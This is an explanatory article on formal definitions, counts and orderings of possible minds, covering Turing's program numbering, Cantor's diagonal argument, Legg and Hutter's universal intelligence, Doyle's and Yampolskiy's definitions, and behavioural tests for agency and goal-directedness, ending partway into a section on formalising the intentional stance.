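# Formal definitions, counts and orderings of possible minds

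## Programs, agents and the idea of a space of minds

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist. It includes human and animal minds, minds that engineers might build, and minds that evolution could have produced but did not. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about it in 1984 in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", and computer scientists have since tried to describe it mathematically. They have proposed rules for what belongs in the set, counted and classified its members, and tried to rank them by intelligence. This work raises the question of what anyone can say about every possible mind, and how much of the answer depends on the notation used to describe them.

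Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives an often-repeated picture of the space in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on Read the Sequences. He puts all humans in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in the design of their brains. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, perhaps far cleverer than ours but still recognisably people. A wider region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and beyond it lies everything else that would count as a mind. All these minds belong to a still larger space of optimisation processes, where Yudkowsky also puts natural selection. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* uses "artificial intelligence" for everything outside the human dot, so the answers to most questions about what an AI would do depend on which design is meant. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy,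 in *The space of minds*, represents all animal intelligence as a single point or "a little cloud", and traces it to one very specific kind of optimisation.

The picture works as a warning against assuming that other minds resemble ours. It is not yet mathematics, because it has no rule for what counts as a point or how much room a group of points takes up. Without such a rule, "tiny" has no definite meaning, because stretching the paper around the dot can make humans fill half the map. Yudkowsky comes closest to a rule when he counts the minds that a trillion bits can specify, which treats a mind as a string of symbols. The theory of such strings goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

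### Programs as numbers

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines everything it does. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a rule gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states and starts on a blank tape, where a blank counts as 0. In state 1, scanning 0, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2, scanning 0, it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1. It therefore prints 010101… without end. The full table has two more rules for scanning a 1, but the machine never scans one.

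Turing devised a way to write any such table as a single number. State 1 becomes DA and state 2 becomes DAA; the symbol 0 becomes D and the symbol 1 becomes DC; R stands for a move to the right, and a semicolon opens each rule. The two working rules of the example are then ;DADDRDAA and ;DAADDCRDA. Replacing A, C, D, R and the semicolon with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 turns the pair into 7313353117311332531. Adding the two idle rules makes the number much longer but does not change the output, so different numbers can describe machines that behave the same way, although each number describes at most one machine.

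Since a program is a string, one machine can take another's program as its input. Turing's universal machine keeps another machine's rules on one part of its tape and a record of that machine's progress on another. It finds the rule that fits the latest state and symbol, writes out the next step, and repeats. One fixed machine can therefore simulate every Turing machine. A personal computer is also universal until it runs out of memory. Something is computable if some program works it out, however long that takes. Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can. To measure a program's length, one must first choose a universal machine to run it on, called the reference machine.

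### Countable and uncountable sets

A set is countable if some list contains all its members, each at a finite position. Programs form a countable set. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) lists the programs of a machine with the alphabet 0, 1 and the comma. The empty program comes first, then the three programs of one symbol, then the nine of two symbols, and so on. There are finitely many programs of each length, so every program has a finite position in the list.

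Infinite sequences of 0s and 1s do not fit into any list. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows why. Suppose a list begins

- **0**101…
- 1**1**11…
- 00**1**0…
- 000**0**…

The first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on down the diagonal give 0110…, and flipping each digit gives 1001…. This new sequence differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list. The same method produces a missing sequence for any other list, so the set of infinite sequences is uncountable. Since programs are countable, almost all infinite sequences have no program that prints them.

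A countable set may have no enumeration, meaning a list that a program can produce. For example, the machines that go on printing digits for ever are countable, because each has a number, but no program can list exactly these machines. If one could, a second program could run the first machine on the list as far as its first digit, the second as far as its second digit, and so on, flipping each digit as it went. The second program would print digits for ever and yet differ from every machine on the list, so the list would be incomplete. Turing used a diagonal argument of this sort to prove that some problems have no mechanical solution. If a definition of minds admits only programs, the set of possible minds is at most countable, but there may be no program that lists them all.

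### Can a program be a mind?

All of this applies to minds only if programs can be minds. Computationalism is the view that the mind is literally a computing system. On the strong form of this view, which is the one that matters here, running the right program is enough for having a mind. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates all minds with software before he proves anything about their number or size.

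The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* sets out the philosopher David Chalmers's careful defence of the strong form. On his view, a mental state is defined by its place in a pattern of causes and effects. A computation describes such a pattern but leaves open what the parts are made of, so anything with the right pattern, in neurons or in silicon, has the mental states too. The conclusion follows if the first premise is true, but Chalmers bases that premise on an analysis of how people talk about minds, and someone who thinks the material matters has no reason to accept it.

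Some philosophers reject the computational theory of mind. They argue that a simulated thought need not be a thought, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. John Searle added that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of any program, in which case the wall runs every program. Computationalists usually answer that a real implementation must also meet further conditions, for instance that it would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. This answers Searle's objection about the wall but not the one about simulation. The computational theory remains the main paradigm in cognitive science, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, although several rival approaches now compete with it. A theorem about all programs holds whether or not the theory is true, but reading it as a theorem about all minds requires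 accepting the theory.

### Agents and environments

A different approach describes a mind by how it acts in response to what happens to it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter adopt a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back percepts. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

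Their Two Coins Game is an example of this loop. In each cycle two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and how the coins land is the observation. The environment is the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so the best strategy is to guess 1 every time. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better, and a good player who kept count would eventually switch.

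A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess 1 until the record suggests a bias". Legg and Hutter also allow a policy to choose at random, with fixed probabilities for each history. They do not restrict how a policy is produced, so it could come from an algorithm, an incomputable function or a human pressing buttons. An environment is the corresponding rule for percepts, which gives the probability of each possible next percept. The set of all such rules is uncountable, and many of them have no finite description, so Legg and Hutter keep only the computable ones. A computable environment can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign equal probability to heads and tails, even though no program can predict a typical endless run of coin tosses.

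To compare policies one also needs a score. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V = (1/Γ) × E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive cycles, and E is the average over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, and dividing by it keeps V from exceeding 1. With fair coins, the expected reward for "always guess 1" is ½ in every cycle, so its value is ½ for any γ.

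In other cases, which agent scores higher depends on γ. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle and another that averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it explores, then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. With γ at 0.95, the first agent's value is 0.90 and the explorer's is about 0.21. With γ at 0.999, the explorer's value rises to about 0.94, while the first agent's stays at 0.90. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to depend on the choice of γ, so they eventually drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The environments then set the preference between early and late rewards.

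### Complexity and the universal prior

An agent's value in one environment is little evidence of its general ability, and averaging over infinitely many environments requires weights, since they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

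Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly. The complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. The K of an environment is the K of its position in a list of environments, with that position written as a string. However, no program can compute K for every string.

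The weight of an environment is then 2^−K. An environment with a K of 3 gets ⅛, and one with a K of 13 gets 1/8192. Each extra bit halves the weight because it halves the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Schmidhuber defines the weight of a string directly as the chance of guessing some program for it. A universal prior need not use these exact weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the term to any weighting that gives every environment in its class a positive weight, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. That class is slightly wider than the class of computable environments.

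K depends on the reference machine, but by the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is because any universal machine B can run the programs of another machine A if it first receives a translator. If the translator is 40 bits long, a string whose shortest program on A has 100 bits needs at most 140 bits on B, and a string that needs a million bits on A needs at most 1,000,040 on B. A translator from B to A bounds the change in the other direction in the same way.

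Researchers disagree about how much the choice of machine matters. Schmidhuber concludes that it is unimportant, and Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for any reasonable machine, but Leike and Hutter call the choice "a big open question". Schmidhuber's conclusion is reasonable for the length of long programs, since a difference of 40 bits is negligible in a program of a million bits, but the same difference changes a weight by a factor of about a trillion.

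### Total and partial orders

A total order ranks every pair of items, allowing ties, whereas a partial order may leave some pairs unranked. The Two Coins Game can produce either, depending on how one compares the policies. The table gives the values of three simple policies with two sets of coins.

| Policy | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
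| Always guess 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always guess 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Suppose one policy ranks above another exactly when it does at least as well with both sets of coins and better with at least one. Guessing 1 and guessing 2 then both rank above guessing 0, but neither ranks above the other, because each does better with one set of coins. This partial order doesn't depend on which set of coins matters more.

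A weighted average ranks every pair of agents. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, is such an average over all computable environments, with weights 2^−K. In the small case, equal weights put guessing 2 ahead by 0.53 to 0.34. On a reference machine where the program for the fair coins is two bits shorter than the program for the biased ones, the fair coins get four times the weight of the biased ones, and guessing 1 leads by 0.44 to 0.36. The invariance theorem allows a shift of two bits between machines, so it cannot rule out this reversal.

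## Formal definitions of a possible mind

Ranking possible minds requires deciding what counts as one, and researchers disagree about this. Some start from psychological theories, some start from programs, and others look only at behaviour.

### Minds as realised theories

The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1982), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, identifies possible minds with "narrowly realized" psychological theories. His example of a soda machine shows what the words mean. The machine charges ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes. A theory of it asserts that there are two states, S0 and S5, which work as follows:

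| State | Nickel (5 cents) | Dime (10 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Go to S5 | Dispense a soda, stay in S0 |
| S5 | Dispense a soda, go to S0 | Dispense a soda and a nickel, go to S0 |

S5 is the machine's record of having taken five cents. The theory doesn't specify what the states are made of, so they could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit. Anything with two states related in these ways *realises* the theory. In logic, it is called a model of the theory, meaning that it makes all the theory's sentences true. A psychological theory works the same way, with beliefs, desires or other mental states in place of S0 and S5.

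A realisation is *narrow* if the theory, as applied to the system, refers only to the system's own states. The table's description is not narrow because it mentions sodas. The machine only sends a signal to the dispenser, and it sends the same signal when the rack is empty and no soda falls. Replacing the sodas with signals makes the description narrow.

People are harder to describe narrowly. "If Fred wants something and M would achieve it, Fred wants to do M" is not narrow, because it makes Fred's wants depend on facts he may not know. Changing it to "Fred believes that M would achieve it" fixes this, but what a belief is about can also depend on the outside world. If someone who has lost track of the days thinks "yesterday was beautiful" on a Wednesday, the thought is about Tuesday, even if they have Monday in mind. Doyle concludes that a strictly narrow theory can mention only sentences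 in a person's internal language, without their meanings. These languages may differ between people and change over a lifetime, so he ends up with a separate theory for each person at each moment. He admits that this seems to give up the generality he wanted, and he offers no remedy.

He still insists on narrowness, for two reasons. The first is that it helps predict behavior. If Fred believes that his program has a bug, he will probably look for it whether or not it exists. The second reason comes from AI. A program that revises its own beliefs can consult only its present state, so its rules must refer to that state. One such rule is "if I believe that it is Monday and have no belief that it is a holiday, I should believe that the shop is open", which the program can follow without checking the calendar or the shop.

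These reasons support the claim that only narrowly realised theories matter to a science of minds. Doyle then assumes the converse, which doesn't follow, and counts every narrowly realised theory as a possible mind. He defends this step as useful and presents the definition as a starting point. He warns that it may be impossible to define the set of minds in advance, just as biologists had to give up defining living things.

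### What the definition lets in

The science Doyle has in mind would sort minds into equivalence classes, whose members have the same organisation. A soda machine built of levers and one built of circuits belong to the same class, because each state of one matches a state of the other and matched states respond to coins in the same way. A looser relation connects detailed theories with general ones. A machine that also counted its sales would have an S0 and an S5 for every possible count, but ignoring the count would leave the original two states. Similarly, ignoring the details of a particular person's psychology should leave a general human psychology.

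Doyle wants to assume as little as possible before classifying minds, so his definition is neutral on four questions: ontology, complexity, determinism and effectiveness. A theory may use beliefs and desires, Freud's ego and id, or just the numbered states of a machine. There is no minimum complexity, so minds range from a soda machine to Tolstoy. A mental state may have one possible successor or several. The definition also doesn't require a mind to be effective, meaning that a mechanical procedure could carry out its operations. Doyle thinks the fact that machines can compute only what Turing machines can is probably just an empirical fact about our universe. Other universes might have stronger machines, and he calls it "chauvinism" to exclude their inhabitants. Each question then becomes a way to classify minds.

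Because of this neutrality, any object counts as a possible mind when paired with an accurate description of its insides. Examples include the universe with the laws of physics as its psychology, the US economy with a correct economic theory, *Hamlet* with a correct analysis of the play, and the natural numbers with the axioms of arithmetic. Requiring the description to be narrow does not exclude these cases, because narrowness depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Even the original description of the soda machine, which includes the sodas, becomes narrow if the system includes the rack.

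Doyle dislikes the "intellectual imperialism" of this result but defends the definition. He argues that its breadth does no harm because the science aims to draw distinctions, and researchers would soon separate physics from psychology again. This defence is fair for classification, but it is less help to anyone who wants to prove something about all possible minds, because the proof would also have to hold for *Hamlet*.

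He also considers the breadth unavoidable if the science is to cover both trivial minds and minds that no machine could run. A science of minds needs to include oddities, just as group theory, a branch of algebra, includes "monster" groups. But a narrower rule, requiring a mind to change state in response to inputs, would also cover both kinds of mind. It would exclude *Hamlet* and the natural numbers while keeping the soda machine, the uncomputable minds and probably the economy.

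His remaining reply is that the structures of physics, the constitutions of governments and the articles of religious faiths are all ideas in human minds, so a science of every mental structure must include them anyway. This confuses an idea with its object. An economist's theory of inflation is part of her mind, but that doesn't mean the economy has a mind.

The revised version, Doyle (1991), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, keeps the definition and all three replies. It adds that the definition is neutral about what human thinking is. It also adds that a possible mind in this sense need not have the understanding that Searle denied to programs, so the soda machine can be one without understanding anything.

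### Minds as programs

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, starts from a more demanding idea of a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment". He considers only minds that can interact with their surroundings, which excludes rocks. He then treats the space of minds as the set of programs that would show intelligence if properly embodied. *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023), a later version, still starts by treating all minds as software.

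A program on a disk might show intelligence if someone ran it, but until then it is not an instantiated intelligence. Yampolskiy often speaks of mind *designs*, and a design belongs to the space of possible minds even when nothing embodies it. He does not say how much intelligence a program must show. He relies on Legg's work for the meaning of intelligence, and that work gives agents a score, so someone still has to choose the score at which a program counts as a mind.

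His argument for equating minds with programs starts from materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. If materialism is true, he argues, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds must be possible, and these would be programs like any other. But materialism is usually a claim about our world. Even if every actual mind is physical, an immaterial one might still be possible and would then belong in the space of all possible minds. The program view also doesn't need materialism. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, and Doyle points out that a ghost could fill that role as well as a brain or a computer could.

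Going from materialism to simulation requires the further assumption that a Turing machine can compute everything that goes on in a physical mind. Materialism doesn't guarantee this, because a process might follow physical laws and still be beyond any program. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland describes imaginary machines, both analogue and digital, that compute more than a universal Turing machine can, and argues that Turing never claimed such machines were impossible. They are no evidence that brains do anything uncomputable, but they do show that "physical" doesn't mean "programmable". Whether the assumption holds for human minds depends on physics, but using it to define all possible minds excludes any that a Turing machine can't simulate, such as those that might exist in universes with more powerful machines. Even an accurate simulation of a mind is itself a mind only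 if computationalism is true.

Yampolskiy agrees that "a string is not a mind", so he assumes that a universal Turing machine is available to serve as the body and run any program, in a real or simulated environment. This assumption is harmless if one only wants to know what a given program would do on a given machine. But it doesn't specify which universal machine to use, and a string that encodes a clever program on one may be nonsense on another, so "this number is a mind" has a definite meaning only after one has chosen a reference machine.

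A body must also let a mind interact with the world. A standard Turing machine has all its input on the tape before it starts, whereas a mind receives new input as it runs. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* accepts that Turing machines can compute every computable function, but argues that their standard way of working does not cover everything machines can do. To make a Turing machine interactive, one can simply run its program afresh in each cycle, with the whole history so far as input, and take its output as the next action. The program then maps histories to actions, which is all an agent does in Legg and Hutter's theory.

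### Agents as functions

Legg and Hutter define an agent by its policy alone, and any policy counts as an agent. They wanted a measure of intelligence that applied to every kind of system, so a definition that mentioned neurons or code would have been too restrictive.

A thermostat is a very simple case. Its percepts are "cold" and "warm", its actions are "heat on" and "heat off", and its policy depends only on the latest percept. Percepts in this theory also include a reward, so a formal description of the thermostat has to add one, but the reward doesn't affect the policy.

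AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Hutter, is at the other extreme. It starts with a universal prior over environments, updates the weights using its history, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The Two Coins Game is a miniature version with only two environments, the fair coins and the biased coins. If their starting weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the agent guesses 1. If the first toss gives two heads, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45, because two heads are more likely with the biased coins. Guessing 2 now scores higher than guessing 1 (0.50 against 0.36), so the agent switches. AIXI does the same with infinitely many environments. No program can carry out that calculation exactly, but AIXI still counts as an agent because it is a well-defined function.

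Under this definition, two agents with the same policy are the same agent, however they compute their actions. A program that works out each reply is therefore the same agent as a lookup table that stores the same replies. Speed makes no difference either, because the environment waits for each action. Two agents that choose the same actions are identical even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a century. Yampolskiy, by contrast, counts a copy of a mind with a delay added after every step as a different mind.

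An agent of this sort also has no body that could wear out. The environment can send it low rewards but can never change its policy. People fit this description only with adjustments. A policy must give an action for every history, including histories that last ten thousand years, and people die long before that. Their responses also depend on whether they are tired or drunk. One could include such conditions in the percepts or allow for them in the probabilities, but Yampolskiy prefers to say that a drunk person is, in effect, temporarily a different mind.

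### Sloman's refusal of a single boundary

Sloman's 1984 paper advised against looking for a test of what counts as a mind. According to Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman wanted researchers to "abandon the idea that there is one major boundary" between things with minds and things without. He did not want to replace that boundary with a smooth scale either, because he expected the space of possible minds to have many discontinuities and extremes.

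He proposed that researchers classify what different systems can do, including internal achievements such as recognising a face, and then explain which mechanisms make each ability possible. The survey would include thermostats, bacteria, apes and people, and researchers would not have to decide which of them have minds.

*An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, a later paper by Sloman, applies this approach to self-awareness. A program that checks whether two stored values are equal in a sense examines its own state. If that were enough, nearly every program would be self-aware, which is not what most people mean by the term. Sloman therefore lists abilities that such a program lacks. It cannot compare its present state with an earlier one, because it discards the information once it has made its choice. It deals only in small details and cannot form a summary such as "this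 problem is harder than the last one". It also cannot monitor its own progress while working on a task. A system could have some of these abilities without the others, so there are several dividing lines rather than one.

Yampolskiy cites Sloman's 1984 paper and presents his own as another step towards the same goal, but he returns to a yes-or-no test when he defines his set. He needs the test because he can't count minds or prove theorems about all of them without first defining the set. Doyle is closer to Sloman than he first appears, since his boundary excludes almost nothing and the distinctions he draws inside it matter more. Those distinctions are hard to make precise. Sloman complains that researchers lack good concepts for comparing designs or describing what each design has to achieve, and that they often use the same word in different senses.

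### Five cases compared

The table applies the three definitions to the same five cases. Sloman's approach has no column because it gives no verdicts.

| Case | Narrowly realised theory | Program that would show intelligence | Function from histories to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with a theory of its internal signals | Only if very little intelligence is enough | Yes, once someone adds a reward |
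| Person | Yes, with any accurate theory of the person's inner states | Yes, if a program can simulate a person | Yes, once someone fills in a response to every history |
| Program that nobody has run | Yes as a text, like *Hamlet*; the running program would be a separate mind | Yes, if it would show intelligence when run | Only through the policy it would follow |
| AIXI | Yes, as a mathematical structure | No, because no program computes it | Yes |
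| National economy | Yes, with a correct economic theory | Only if a program could simulate it and would count as intelligent | Only after someone chooses its actions, percepts and reward |

The definitions differ most clearly on AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory. Equating minds with programs excludes AIXI because it is incomputable, although computable approximations to it could still qualify.

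Which agent an economy counts as depends largely on how someone describes it. One economist might treat exports as its actions and foreign prices as its percepts, while another might choose government spending and tax receipts. They would get two different agents from the same country. Similarly, Doyle calls minds "theory-relative", and one person can realise both a theory of beliefs and desires and a theory of bare machine states. If a mind is an object paired with a theory, that person counts as at least two possible minds.

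## Judging a mind by its behaviour

In Legg and Hutter's theory, a rock counts as an agent if someone specifies its policy, which is to do nothing whatever happens. Many researchers want a stricter test that picks out systems with goals or beliefs. Their proposed tests rely mainly on what a system does, or would do if conditions changed.

### Beliefs for thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather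 or itself.

McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing these beliefs to it. But thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs describe all of them. Ascribing beliefs can also help to find faults. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a valve was stuck. His draft *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983) adds that leaving out such easy cases would be like starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing.

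McCarthy sets criteria for a whole scheme of beliefs, to stop people ascribing any belief they like. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with new observations and, together with the machine's goals, account for what it does. If two schemes explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so we should ascribe none to a stone. He concedes that the criteria are vague, but he doubts that very different schemes will often satisfy them equally well, just as a long cryptogram almost never has two solutions. His schemes assign beliefs to a machine's internal states, so he does not rely on behaviour alone.

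The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this approach the *intentional stance*, and distinguished it from the *physical stance*, in which an observer predicts the system's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he compared beliefs to a pattern in a grid of dots, which is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every dot, even if a few dots don't fit. He accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same dots, with no further fact about which is correct.

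Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?" (1996) defines an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. By this definition, a thermostat is an agent because the heat it turns on changes its next reading, but a payroll program is not, because it runs once and its output doesn't normally affect its next input. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) quotes another definition, which separates agents from subroutines by their persistence. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) revisits Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 distinction between a weak notion of agency, based on features such as autonomy and initiative, and a stronger one that adds belief and intention. An observer cannot see an agenda or an intention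 directly, so anyone applying a formal test has to infer it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's two stances into rival hypotheses about a trajectory, the record of a system's inputs and outputs. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, whereas an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible rule, find the probability that it would produce the observed outputs. The weighted average over all the rules is D.
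2. For each possible goal, find the best action at every step, and assume that the agent takes it except for occasional errors. The weighted average over all goals and error rates is A.
3. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as A / (A + D).

One test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is treated as a device, it reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The alternative is to treat it as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons. In the table, a lower score means a better explanation, and each extra point means the trajectory is about 2.7 times less likely under that explanation.

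| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

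The first four results seem right, although Orseau and colleagues did not compare them with human judgements. The last two depend heavily on which hypotheses are available. The triangle that changed balloons counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. If agents cannot switch, the agent score is 92.1 and the device hypothesis scores better. The method gives the random triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, but guessing among the four moves would score 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis.

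Orseau and colleagues also consider admitting every computable rule and giving shorter programs more weight. One of those programs can take any goal and work out the best actions for it. If that program is 200 bits long, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding about 200 bits to the description, however long its trajectory. This limits the advantage of the agent hypothesis, and the limit depends on the reference machine. A prior that also penalises slow programs would raise the limit, but then almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving goals less weight, so the balance between the two hypotheses is partly the researcher's choice.

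### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on actual behaviour may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any agent could. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

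The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter instead puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, the location of the cheese affects its policy. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way to the one it chooses should have a similar effect.

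A further experiment distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, such as that agents always choose optimally and that separate agents don't share a goal. When a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm merges them into a single agent, so anyone using it to count minds would count one instead of two.

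A policy may already contain the information this test needs, because it covers histories in which the cheese keeps turning up on the left. The policy of a mouse that learns from experience therefore includes how the mouse adapts. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended. They count the whole training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world.

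### A thermostat and a maze-solver

This example shows how the two tests can give different results. A thermostat receives ten "cold" and ten "warm" readings, and turns the heating on after each cold one and off after each warm one. A robot passes twenty identical junctions in a maze, turns left at ten and right at ten, and reaches the exit by the shortest route.

With two possible actions, the device formula used by Orseau and colleagues gives 1/(n + 1) for each kind of input to which the system has responded in the same way n times. The thermostat has responded in the same way ten times to each of its two kinds of input, so D is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. Under the agent hypothesis, twenty best actions in a row give 1/21, divided by the number of goals considered. If there are three goals, and the other two fit too badly to matter, A is 1/63 and the thermostat is an agent with probability 0.66.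 Adding three more goals that the thermostat doesn't pursue lowers the probability to 0.49, which makes it slightly more likely to be a device. This fits Orseau and colleagues' description of thermostats as being on a "knife edge" between the stances.

The robot is a much clearer case. All the junctions look the same, so a model that treats the robot as a device reacting only to what it sees cannot predict which way it will turn. The formula gives D a value of about 1 in 3.9 million. With six possible exits as goals, A is 1/126, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.99997.

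To apply the test of Kenton and colleagues to the thermostat, an experimenter reverses the heater so that turning it on cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change. For the robot, the experimenter moves the exit and supplies a new map. A robot that plans its route will turn differently and pass, but one that replays a stored list of twenty turns will go to the old exit and fail, even though the Bayesian test gave it the same 0.99997.

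Watching a robot in more mazes would expose a limited list of stored responses, but not the philosopher Ned Block's lookup table, which stores a response for every case. Nobody can test the robot in every maze, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for working out from a program's code how it will behave in every case.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness can also be a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For each level of success at the goal, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level. It then takes the one that best predicts the system's actual choices and compares it with random guessing.

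In one example, a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best available prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

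Doubling all the utilities (the measures of how good each outcome is) does not change the score, and any goal the system cannot affect scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the location of the cheese predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make such scores negative, but they keep the simpler version.

For twenty choices between two options, the maximum is 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9. The thermostat and the maze-solver both reach it, because each always takes the best action for its goal. The measure compares a goal with chance rather than with a mechanical rule, so it can't show the difference between them that appeared in the Bayesian test. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes another score, which compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one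 more goal-directed than the other. That score depends on which two the researcher picks.

If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search through a set of candidate goals. The score depends heavily on which candidates are in the set, because if one of them rewards the system for doing exactly what it already does, the system gets the maximum score as long as it never acts at random.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

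*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows how easy it is to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. It represents the system's beliefs as an imagined environment and its goal as a success signal in that environment. An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other policy would have a better chance than the system's own of succeeding at least once.

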